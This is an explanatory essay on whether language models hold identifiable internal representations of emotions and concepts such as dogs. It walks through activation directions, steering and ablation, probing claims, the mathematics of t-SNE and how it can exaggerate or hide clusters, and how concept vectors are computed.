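# Do Language Models Have Identifiable Internal Representations of Emotions and of Concepts Such as Dogs?

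## What it means for a model to represent a concept

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict which piece of text comes next. To make each prediction, the network computes many intermediate numbers from the input text. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside such networks, including whether some of these numbers correspond to things people have words for, such as an emotion like fear or a category like dogs.

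*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) studied LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. It reported that the model's internal numbers fall into separate clusters for six emotions when plotted with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat page. It also reported that adding an emotion's vector to those numbers changes the tone and behaviour of the model's replies. The paper has no t-SNE plot for dogs, but it shows sample outputs in which a vector made the model write more or less about them.

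Whether the model represents fear or dogs depends on what "represent" means. Researchers use the word in several senses, some much easier to demonstrate than others.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each, called the token's embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer, the design behind most current language models, as keeping a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. This vector starts out as the embedding. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix, which gives every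 token in the vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next.

Layers also contain attention heads, which copy information from one token's residual stream to another's, so the vector at one word comes to hold information about other words too. In "my dog died this morning", the vector at "morning" begins as the embedding of "morning", and a few layers later it may well also carry information about a death and a dog.

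The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. LLaMA-7B, one of the two models in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, has 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation. A text of a hundred tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers, and people can learn little from looking at them directly.

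Suppose instead that an activation had three entries, and that somebody had worked out that the *direction* for happiness was v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The model reads a sentence, and the activation at the last token is h = (2, 1, 3). To find how far h extends along v, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up:

h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6

This is the projection of h on v (v has length 1, so no rescaling is needed), and researchers read it as the strength of the concept at that token. A different sentence gives the activation (4, 5, −3). Its entries are mostly bigger, but its projection is 2.4 + 0 − 2.4 = 0, which by this measure means no happiness. Zou and colleagues score activations with the same dot product and call the direction a "reading vector".

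*Steering* means adding a direction to an activation while the model runs, and *ablation* means removing it. For example, adding 2v to the second activation gives (5.2, 5, −1.4), which has a projection of 2. Subtracting 3.6v from the first gives (−0.16, 1, 0.12), which has a projection of zero.

### One neuron or many

In that example, no single entry shows whether happiness is present. The first entry is larger for the sentence without happiness than for the sentence with it. Real networks could have had one unit per concept instead, and the early evidence for this was mixed.

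The best-known example of a concept spread over many entries comes from word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) describes how subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Queen". Moving from "Man" to "Woman" changes numbers across the whole vector, and roughly the same change leads from "King" to "Queen", so the space seems to have a direction for gender. This method works better on some tests than others. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but under 30% in a larger one.

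The best-known case of a single unit came four years later, in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network (a design that predates the transformer) only to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. When they then fitted a classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones, they noticed that it relied almost entirely on one of the network's 4,096 units. A simple threshold on this unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. The unit also affected what the network wrote. When its value was held at +1, the network produced glowing reviews, and at −1 it produced complaints, although some included a kind sentence.

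That is very close to a happiness neuron, but there are two reasons not to expect the same in the residual stream of a transformer. First, nothing in the design makes the individual entries special. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves identically, even though every entry now means something different. Second, there are far fewer entries than concepts. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah mentions that his team had resolved 13 million separate features in one model's activations. He argues that even this must be a small part of the total, because the features covered some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops there. The residual stream has some tens of thousands of entries at most, so it can't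 have one for each concept. But a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles, so a model can represent many more concepts as directions, with a little interference between them.

(A lone neuron is also a direction, one like (0, 1, 0) that happens to line up with an entry. So looking for directions would find a sentiment neuron too, if there were one.)

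Zou and colleagues describe this choice in terms borrowed from neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains cognition the way he explained reflexes, by tracing which neuron connects to which. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons and treats the wiring as a detail to fill in later. They place most earlier interpretability work, which searched for circuits of individual neurons, on the Sherringtonian side and their own on the Hopfieldian. They give two reasons not to rely on circuits alone. Finding a circuit takes a lot of manual effort, and some networks keep working when researchers delete entire layers, which is odd if everything depends on particular connections. The second reason seems weaker, since a circuit can have backups. Using the method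 doesn't require settling the dispute, because the representation of an emotion can be *population-level*, meaning that many neurons carry it jointly, and also have a wiring diagram that researchers could eventually work out.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a network stores concepts as directions has a name, the linear representation hypothesis. In plain words: each concept has its own direction, the strength of the concept is how far the activation extends along it, and a network holds several concepts at once by adding them together. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the simplest version as

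h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where h is the activation and each c is the vector for one concept. With strengths included, each term becomes a number times a fixed direction. A sentence about a frightened dog would, on this picture, have an activation made up of so much "dog", so much "fear" and a good deal else.

Olah, who helped to popularise the hypothesis, says his earlier definition conflated the idea that concepts combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling with the idea that each concept needs only one dimension. The first idea could hold without the second, and for some concepts it seems to. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions to describe.

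*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family", and Lee and colleagues make a similar complaint. The strong version, that all concepts are directions, is false because there are counterexamples like the weekdays. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because any concept found to have no direction can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues propose setting aside the general hypothesis and stating each claim for a specific model, place in the network, concept and set of texts.

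How we define a concept can change whether we find it in a model. In one experiment, researchers trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of a small model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Classifiers trained to distinguish black stones from white were only 62 to 75% accurate, but those trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99%. The model had the information about the board in both cases, but only the second description matched a direction in its activations. The same could happen with emotions. "Fear" might mean that a text mentions fear, that a character is afraid, or that the next sentence will sound afraid, and one direction may not cover all of these.

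### Three claims, and the experiments that support them

"The model represents fear" can mean any of the following, in rising order of strength:

- *Decoding*: it is possible to tell from the activations whether a text involves fear.
- *Direction*: a single fixed direction is enough to tell.
- *Use*: the model itself relies on that direction in producing its output.

A model's activations are a transformed copy of the text, so a sufficiently powerful classifier can recover from them much of what a reader could work out from the text. The classifier, rather than the model, may be doing most of the computation this requires. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) warns that a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, can under some conditions beat chance even when the property is linguistically meaningless noise. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) says that probing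 shows what information the model *could* use, which is an upper bound on what it does use.

The direction claim is stronger, because a dot product can do little computation of its own. For a yes-or-no concept, the claim is that there is a vector w and a number b such that w · h + b gives the right label over the chosen set of texts, with an average error below a stated tolerance. Lee and colleagues call this a claim about the *formation* of a representation. They distinguish it sharply from the claim about *use*, and they think much of the literature confuses the two.

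Philosophers make nearly the same distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out the criteria of Harding (2023), who holds that a system represents a property when its activations carry information about the property and the system uses that information to perform a task. The 2025 paper objects to including the task in the definition because this makes every claim of representation narrow. The objection has some merit, but for emotions the narrowness seems useful to me because it helps prevent claims that are too general. A model might use a fear direction to continue a ghost story but not to answer a question about tax.

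Tying the claim to a task keeps those two cases apart.

To test such claims, Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment. A *correlation* experiment uses the direction to score new texts, preferably unlike those used to find it, and checks the scores against the correct answers. A match is evidence that the concept can be decoded and that it is represented as a direction, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that direction.

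*Manipulation* means strengthening or weakening the activation along the direction and comparing the output with that of the untouched model. In the toy example, this meant adding 2v. If the output changes as expected, the direction has a causal effect, which is evidence that the model uses it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a researcher can push activations to values that no ordinary text would produce, and the model's behavior at those values may be a poor guide to its normal behavior.

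In *ablation*, the researcher removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction and measures how much worse the model performs, much as neuroscientists study the effects of lesions. A drop in performance suggests that the model needed the direction, provided that the removal did no wider damage. If performance does not drop, the model may never have used the direction, or it may also hold the same information elsewhere.

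*Recovery* is the most demanding of the four. Researchers remove the concept completely, put back only the direction, and see whether performance returns. If it does, the direction is sufficient, and the effect can't be due to something that merely tends to accompany it. The difficult part is removing the concept completely.

These experiments can give different results for the same concept. Zou and colleagues tried several ways of computing a direction for utility, meaning how desirable a situation is. The direction from logistic regression, a standard classifier, was the most accurate at picking the better of two scenarios, yet strengthening or suppressing it changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. A direction computed from the difference between two prompts did well on both correlation and manipulation, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The difference between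 the averages of the two groups did best across correlation, manipulation and termination. Detecting fear accurately from a model's activations therefore does not guarantee that the model uses the direction found. Most of the paper's experiments test correlation and manipulation. It reports both kinds of evidence for emotions, and examples of manipulation for dogs.

### Concepts and states

Zou and colleagues classed dogs among "non-numerical concepts", unlike utility and probability, which come in amounts. Dogs are concrete, but a direction for dogs can still be abstract in the sense that it isn't tied to one wording. It should respond to "puppy", "spaniel" and a sentence about something barking at the postman, not just to the word "dog". The emotion scenarios in the same paper follow this idea by avoiding words that would reveal the emotion.

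Nobody who finds a dog direction in a model concludes that the model is a dog, but people who find a sadness direction can much more easily conclude that the model is sad. That conclusion needs evidence beyond the model having a concept of sadness.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) distinguish representing an emotion from feeling it. They computed vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. One test message, meant to evoke sadness without naming it, came from a user whose dog had died that morning after fourteen years. A high reading on the "sad" vector there could reflect the user's grief or the kind of reply that is coming, and neither requires the model to be grieving. The researchers found that the vectors generally track whichever emotion is relevant at a given token and don't by themselves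 keep a lasting record of how any character feels, including the AI assistant. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person under an emotion and that are caused by these internal concepts. They stress that the term does not imply subjective experience.

*Representation Engineering* is less consistent. Its section on emotions ends by saying that the aim was to present evidence "rather than proving whether the model possesses emotions". A page earlier, however, it treats the emotion vectors as indicators of the model's own arousal, and takes the success of steering to show that the model tracks its *own* emotional responses. Steering can't show this, because a happiness vector that makes the replies gushing may change only how the model writes. The model could write that way without being happy, just as an author can write a gushing character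 in any mood.

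## Recording activations and plotting them with t-SNE

The 2023 claim about emotion clusters depends on how researchers choose texts that differ in emotion, which activations they keep after running the texts through the model, and how they reduce thousands of dimensions to two for the plot. A poor choice at any step can produce clusters that have little to do with emotion, or hide clusters that reflect it.

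### Choosing the texts and the token

Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write over 1,200 short scenarios for six emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. This list goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman. The scenarios avoid keywords that would reveal the emotion. Examples include "Getting lost in an unfamiliar city without a working phone" for fear and "Finding a worm in your apple" for disgust.

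Without the ban on keywords, every fear scenario could contain the word "afraid", and the activations would then cluster even in a model that represented only the words in the text and not fear. But the ban removes only the most obvious words. Fear scenarios probably still mention strangers, noises and dead phones more often than happiness scenarios do, so the activations could still cluster because of differences in ordinary vocabulary.

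Topic causes a similar problem. Suppose GPT-4's disgust scenarios are mostly about food and its anger scenarios mostly about neighbours and traffic. The plot would then have neat clusters whether it was coloured by emotion or by topic, and nobody could tell from it which of the two the model was representing. Sofroniew and colleagues avoid this by using the same topics for every emotion. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twelve one-paragraph stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics (205,200 stories in total), so topic alone can't separate the emotions.

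When a language model writes the texts, their grammar may also vary with the emotion. Zou and colleagues print one sample scenario per emotion. The samples for fear, disgust and surprise all start with a verb in "-ing" and have no subject ("Getting lost", "Finding a worm", "Receiving a package"), while those for happiness, sadness and anger are complete sentences. Six samples are far too few to show that the whole dataset follows this pattern. But if GPT-4 wrote the scenarios in batches, one emotion at a time, it could easily have used a different grammatical form for each batch. A model that represented only grammar would then separate the first three emotions from the other three.

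Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations from the same model that wrote the stories, so that the stories would contain whatever the model itself associates with each emotion. That is reasonable, but it means that "desperate" in their study stands for what Claude writes when asked for desperation. They read ten random stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the stories conveyed the intended emotion.

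It's also worth checking that the model writing the stories followed the instruction not to name the emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used an independent collection of stories written by a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, under the same instructions that Sofroniew and colleagues gave to Claude. The collection's creators had to discard 493 of its 1,300 texts, nearly all because they named an emotion.

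Every token has its own activation, but a plot needs one point per scenario, so the researcher must choose which tokens to use. Zou and colleagues use the last token by default. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's activation can draw on the whole text, and the model also uses it to predict what comes next. Sofroniew and colleagues instead average over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion in a story should be apparent. An average depends less on any single token, but it also more closely resembles a tally of which words appear in the story.

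If every scenario ends in a full stop, all the last-token vectors start as the same embedding and can differ only by what the layers copy in from earlier words. The gradual appearance of clusters from early to late layers is then partly a result of choosing the last token.

### How t-SNE draws the plot

The 1,200 recorded activations are points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008 to visualize such data. For each point, the method first calculates how strongly every other point counts as a neighbour. It then searches for a two-dimensional arrangement that gives each point nearly the same neighbours.

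Write d(i, j) for the distance between the activations of texts i and j. The affinity of text i for text j is

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all texts k other than i. The affinities of text i add up to 1, and they fall off quickly with distance. The number σᵢ sets how quickly.

Suppose there are four texts, two fearful and two happy. The squared distance is 1 between texts with the same emotion and 4 between texts with different emotions, and 2σ² = 1 for every text. For the first fearful text, the other fearful text has a weight of exp(−1) = 0.368 and each happy text has a weight of exp(−4) = 0.018. Dividing by the total of 0.405 gives affinities of 0.91 for the other fearful text and 0.045 for each happy text.

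The user picks a *perplexity*, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm searches for the σᵢ that produces it. Perplexity is defined as 2 to the power H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy of the point's affinities. A text with equal affinity to 30 others and none to the rest would have a perplexity of 30. The four texts above have a perplexity of about 1.4, since nearly all the affinity goes to one neighbour. Each point gets its own σᵢ, which is larger in sparse regions than in crowded ones, so differences in density largely vanish from the plot.

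Text i may count j as a closer neighbour than j counts i, so the algorithm averages the two:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

where n is the number of texts. On the page, where text i has the position yᵢ, the affinities follow a different formula:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs. This is the shape of Student's t-distribution, which gives the method its "t". It falls off much more slowly than the exponential. At a distance of 3, exp(−9) is about 0.0001 but 1/(1 + 9) is 0.1. A flat page has too little room to place everything at its proper distance, and the slower curve helps by letting moderately dissimilar points sit far apart.

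Finally, the algorithm moves the points so as to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

t-SNE starts from an arbitrary layout and improves it in small steps. At each step, two texts move closer together if their affinity is higher in the full space than on the page, and further apart if it is lower. The process stops when no small move can improve the layout. The result may not be the best possible layout, and separate runs can produce different ones.

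The best arrangement of the four texts can be calculated exactly. In the full space, a same-emotion pair has e³ ≈ 20 times the affinity of a mixed pair. The page reproduces this ratio, with zero divergence, when the two fearful texts are at one point, the two happy texts are at another, and the points are √(e³ − 1) ≈ 4.4 apart. In the full space, texts with different emotions were only twice as far apart as texts with the same emotion, but on the page texts with the same emotion have no distance between them.

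Implementations of t-SNE also use early exaggeration. According to *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020), modern ones multiply the attraction by 12 for the first 250 steps by default, which helps bring similar points together. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017) proposes exaggerating again at the end. On a million images of handwritten digits, a factor of 12 over the last 250 of 1,000 steps made the clusters contract and look more distinct. The paper recommends this because it makes the plots easier to read, which is true for some purposes. But it also lets somebody make emotion clusters look crisper by changing a plotting option, without changing the activations.

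### The emotion plots

Zou and colleagues recorded activations at all layers of LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and plotted those from early and later layers. They report that the six clusters form gradually across the layers and that each corresponds closely to one emotion. In an appendix, they add scenarios with mixed emotions, such as clearing out a workspace for retirement (happiness and sadness) or finding out about a first child (happiness and fear). The activations for these scenarios form separate clusters.

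The main plot shows that in the later layers, a scenario's nearest neighbours mostly share its emotion label. The algorithm never uses the labels, which only decide the colour of each dot afterwards. It can produce clumps from random noise, but not six clumps that each have one colour. The plot doesn't show whether the neighbours share a label because of emotion, vocabulary, topic or GPT-4's habits. The account of the plots also omits the perplexity and any measure of how separate the clusters are.

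The mixed-emotion clusters are harder to interpret. If emotions combine by addition, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests, bittersweet scenarios should lie somewhere between the happy ones and the sad ones. A separate cluster on a t-SNE plot doesn't show whether they do, because t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve distances between clusters. The scenarios might also be grouped by topic rather than by mixed emotion, since retirement and parenthood are both life milestones.

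Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, made similar plots for a smaller model, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, but designed their experiment very differently. They had GPT-4o-mini write 160 neutral everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, for a total of 480 texts. They gave the model each text six times, once for each of six emotions, with an instruction such as "Always reply in anger". For example, the model had to reply angrily to a text in which a brainstorming session leads to a successful product launch. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, kept the runs in which the reply expressed the requested emotion (nearly 99%), and plotted the activations from each layer using dimensionality reduction.

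In the first layer, the six versions of each text lie on top of one another because they all end in the same token. Distinct emotion clusters start to appear at layer 9 (layers are numbered 0 to 27). By layer 12, anger is next to disgust and sadness is next to fear, while happiness and surprise are relatively isolated. This arrangement stays stable in later layers.

This design removes the topic problem, since all six emotions come with the same 480 texts. But it brings back the keyword, because the instruction names the emotion. The six prompts in each group differ only in that word, so every difference between their activations must come from it. Wang and colleagues' clusters also concern the emotion of the reply that the model is about to write, whereas Zou and colleagues' clusters concern the emotion of the situation that the model reads about.

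A second set of plots makes the role of the word easier to see. For each text, Wang and colleagues subtracted the average of its six activations, which removes whatever the six versions share. What is left already separates by emotion at layer 0, where a linear probe classifies it perfectly. It seems unlikely that a single layer works out what it means to reply in anger. More plausibly, its attention heads have copied over a trace of the word "anger", and the subtraction makes this trace visible. (The paper's main interest is in which neurons and heads cause emotional replies, and the plots are a small part of the case for that.)

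We can't conclude much from the arrangement of the clusters either. Anger could appear next to disgust because the model organises emotions as people do, or because the two words occur in similar contexts in ordinary text. Sofroniew and colleagues also found a sensible arrangement when they sorted their 171 emotion vectors into ten groups and plotted them with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE. Joy, excitement and elation fell into one group, sadness, grief and melancholy into another, and anger, hostility and frustration into a third. They say that this isn't particularly surprising, and that a simple embedding model applied to their stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might give a similar result. They treat the plot as a sanity check, which seems about right.

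### How weak clusters come to look strong

To say how separate two clusters really are, we need a measure that works in the full space. A common one is the *silhouette score*. For each text, let a be its average distance to the other texts with the same label, and let b be its average distance to the texts of whichever other label is nearest. The text's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of the dataset is the average over all texts. It is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, 0 when there is no separation, and negative when texts lie nearer to another group than to their own.

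For the four texts above, the squared distances are 1 and 4, so the distances are 1 and 2, and s = (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. In the plot, all the texts for each emotion fall on the same point, so a is 0 and s is 1, the highest possible score.

If we add 100 to every squared distance, texts with the same emotion are √101 ≈ 10.05 apart, and texts with different emotions are √104 ≈ 10.20 apart. The silhouette score falls to 0.15/10.20, or about 0.015, and a reader would not see two clusters in a table of these distances.

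The t-SNE plot, however, is exactly the same as before. The extra 100 turns each exponential into

exp(−(d² + 100) / 2σ²) = exp(−100 / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The first factor is the same for every pair of texts. It appears in the numerator of p(j|i) and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The affinities are still 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Their entropy hasn't changed, so the same perplexity still gives the same σ. The rest of the algorithm depends only on these affinities, so the best plot is still two dots 4.4 apart, with a silhouette score of 1.

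Something like this added constant probably occurs in real activations. One way to add 100 to every squared distance is to give each text its own axis, at right angles to everything else, and move the text √50 along it. The squared distance between any two texts then grows by 50 + 50. Real texts have many details that other texts don't share, such as a worm and an apple in one scenario and a city and a phone in another. In thousands of dimensions, such differences add a similar amount to the distance between almost any two texts. A shared difference in emotion may add only a little more, and t-SNE in effect removes the large constant part and magnifies what remains.

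Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that t-SNE can produce the same plot from strongly and weakly clustered data. For any dataset divided into clusters and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is only that fraction of the original's, but for which t-SNE has exactly the same possible outputs at every perplexity. A perfectly clustered plot can therefore come from data with any silhouette score between 0 and 1. They also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 single cells, and the two plots are nearly impossible to tell apart.

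Conversely, a companion theorem shows that for any two plots t-SNE can produce, there are two datasets that produce them whose distances differ by as little as one likes. In an example with 200 points that were all equally far from one another, different changes of at most 1% to the distances produced strikingly different plots. High-dimensional data often has nearly equal distances between points, so this case is less unusual than it sounds.

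Adding a single point can remove the clusters from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE displayed as two clusters. When they added one point at the average of the others, the clusters disappeared. The four texts with the added 100 show why. Their midpoint is at a squared distance of about 39 from each of them, while they are at least 101 from one another. The midpoint is therefore each text's nearest neighbour, so it takes most of the affinity and pulls the whole plot together. Bergam and colleagues found a similar weakness in language-model data, using 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, represented by RoBERTa vectors. Adding 220 points placed to connect the topics could halve the plot's silhouette score.

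t-SNE can also hide outliers. When the researchers added 1,100 points far from the BBC articles, the plotted clusters looked as good as before and the added points blended in. Another theorem shows that t-SNE can place a single point only so far from the others, whatever the data. A scenario whose activations are very different from the rest would therefore probably appear at the edge of some emotion's cluster.

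Many people run principal component analysis (PCA) before t-SNE to keep only the directions along which the data vary most. The cancellation is then no longer exact, but Bergam and colleagues still got similar plots from data with very different silhouette scores. UMAP also gave nearly the same plot for the single cells and their impostor.

t-SNE clusters can still reflect real similarities in the data. Adding a constant to all squared distances doesn't change their order, so the impostor's points have the same nearest neighbours as the original's. If a plot of the four texts pairs them by emotion, each text really is closest to the one that shares its emotion, but the reader can't tell from the plot whether it is closer by a lot, as in the first dataset, or by very little, as in the second. Bergam and colleagues also note that ignoring a constant offset may be useful, since it filters out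 high-dimensional noise.

### When t-SNE is guaranteed to find clusters

Theorems also support t-SNE. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proves that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters during its early-exaggeration phase. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) points out a gap in this result. The proof shows that the points of each cluster draw together in the plot, but it doesn't rule out two clusters landing on the same spot. The later paper closes the gap by also tracking the centre of each cluster.

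Their conditions use a typical squared distance b for each cluster ℓ and a single number γ for the whole dataset that limits how uneven the clusters can be.

- The clusters are roughly round. Any two points in a cluster have a squared distance of at least b/(1 + γ), and every point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b.
- The clusters are separate. Two points from different clusters have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of their two b's.
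- No cluster has fewer than a tenth of the average number of points.

Under these conditions, with high probability, t-SNE with early exaggeration will place every point at least twice as far from any point outside its cluster as from any point inside it.

The separation this requires can be small. Round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions have a radius of about √d, but their centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In 4,096 dimensions, that gives clouds of radius 64 with centres 8 apart, and a silhouette score of about 0.004. So the same sensitivity that lets t-SNE exaggerate weak clusters also lets it find clusters that a simpler method would miss. Arora and colleagues show that a random projection onto a plane, for example, needs centres about as far apart as the radius.

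These guarantees mean that if the activations have such clusters, the plot will show them, but a plot with clusters doesn't imply that the activations met the conditions. A plot without clusters doesn't rule out clusters in the activations either, because real data often don't meet the conditions. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yang, Chen and Corander, which found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. This makes plots of emotion activations from early layers especially hard to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' plot of the first layer, the points overlap, yet a linear probe could sort the same activations perfectly once the shared part was removed.

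### What should accompany a plot

A plot of emotion clusters would be much more informative with a few numbers next to it. The most obvious is a separation score, such as the silhouette score. It must be computed from the full activations, because t-SNE exaggerates the separation between clusters and a score computed from the plotted coordinates would too.

In high dimensions this score may well be tiny even when the clusters are real, so it needs to be compared with the scores that arise by chance. To get those, one can shuffle the emotion labels among the texts and recompute the score, perhaps a thousand times. A score of 0.015 is convincing if no shuffled version exceeds 0.002. This test needs a reasonable number of texts. The four above can be paired in only three ways, so a random shuffle produces the correct pairing a third of the time. If the design crosses emotions with topics, the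 labels should be shuffled within each topic so that topic doesn't affect the comparison.

Shuffling the labels guards against chance, but if fear scenarios share words, the true labels will beat the shuffled ones for that reason alone. A baseline that uses only the words can address this. Barenholtz provides one for the stories written by Qwen. He represented each story by the average of its word vectors, which stay the same whatever the context. This average ignores word order, so it is close to a word count that treats similar words as similar. He then computed a direction for each of 12 emotions from these averages, much as Sofroniew and colleagues had done from activations, and tested the directions on 188 stories about new topics.

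The baseline picked the right emotion for 41 to 51% of the stories, depending on which of three sets of word vectors he used. Uniform guessing would get 8.3%. When the baseline ranked stories by how well they matched an emotion, it placed a random story about that emotion above a random story about a different one 84 to 88% of the time, where chance is 50%. Directions made only from the fixed vector for the emotion's name, without any stories, classified 28 to 33% of the stories correctly.

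Barenholtz also tried real internet comments with labels for 27 emotions. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the ranking score by only about one percentage point. So a keyword ban, which both Zou and colleagues and Sofroniew and colleagues rely on, leaves most of the vocabulary signal in place.

This doesn't show that language models only count words. In a related test on sentences about pain and closely matched controls, averaged word vectors scored 85 to 88% on the same ranking measure, while 25 language models scored between 91 and 100%. No such comparison exists for the emotion stories, because the originals are not public. If a model's activations separate the emotions no better than averaged word vectors do, the clusters are no evidence that the model represents anything beyond the vocabulary.

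The last step is to plot the activations at several perplexities. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows why, using simple datasets with known structure. One was 500 random points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. Its plot seemed to have dramatic clusters at a perplexity of 2, but the points were evenly spread at 30. The usual range is 5 to 50, and a cluster that appears only at one end of it may be an artifact. Repeating the run from a different starting layout is a quick extra check, because some datasets produce a different plot each time.

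They also show that a plot can misrepresent the sizes of clusters and the distances between them. Two clusters appeared about the same size although one was ten times as spread out as the other. When they plotted three clusters, two close together and the third much farther away, the gaps looked equal at low perplexities. A perplexity of 50 got the gaps right, but after they raised the number of points per cluster from 50 to 200, none of the perplexities they tried did. So if the fear cluster on a t-SNE plot is large, or far from the happiness cluster, that may mean nothing.

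### Why a plot can't establish a direction

If a plot comes with all of this and the emotions still separate, that would be good evidence that they can be decoded from the activations, but it wouldn't show that fear corresponds to a direction in activation space.

t-SNE gives each activation a position on a page, and the plot's axes have no meaning. It doesn't produce a direction, so there is no vector to project a new text's activations onto or to add to an activation to steer the model. Zou and colleagues had to compute their emotion vectors in a separate step.

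Clusters can exist without any direction that separates them. Arora and colleagues consider two round clouds with the same centre, one between 1.5 and 10 times as spread out as the other. They prove that t-SNE makes the tighter cloud visible as a cluster. But the difference between the two averages is zero, and along any direction the clouds overlap, with one wider than the other. If a model stored calm texts near the centre of its activation space and every kind of agitated text further out, a t-SNE plot could show a "calm" cluster even though no dot product would measure calmness.

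A concept can also have a direction when the separation score is low. Suppose a single axis accounts for the whole difference in emotion between the four texts in the example. Using private axes to add 100 to the squared distances doesn't change the texts' positions on the emotion axis, so that axis still separates the fearful texts from the happy ones perfectly, even though the silhouette score falls from 0.5 to 0.015. If a concept comes in degrees, the texts may spread smoothly along one line instead of forming clusters.

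When activations have more entries than there are texts in the plot, there is almost always a direction that separates the texts by label, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Zou and colleagues had about 1,200 scenarios and more than 4,000 entries per activation, so a direction that separates their scenarios is evidence only if it also works on texts that weren't used to find it.

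## Computing a direction for a concept

To get a direction for happiness, researchers usually collect texts that involve happiness and texts that don't, run both through the model, and compute a vector from the two sets of activations. They can compute this vector in several ways, which can give quite different results for the same texts.

Four made-up activations with two entries each illustrate this. Two happy texts have the activations (3, 2) and (4, 4), and two sad texts have (0, 1) and (1, 3). Suppose the second entry mostly reflects the text's length, so each group has a shorter text and a longer one.

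### The difference between two averages

The simplest recipe averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

The happy texts average (3.5, 3) and the sad ones (0.5, 2), so v = (3, 1). Adding v to the shorter sad text gives (3, 2), which is the shorter happy text, and adding it to the longer sad text gives the longer happy one.

This method assumes that the two groups differ, on average, only in the concept. Any other average difference also ends up in the vector. In the example, the happy texts are slightly longer, so the second entry of v is 1.

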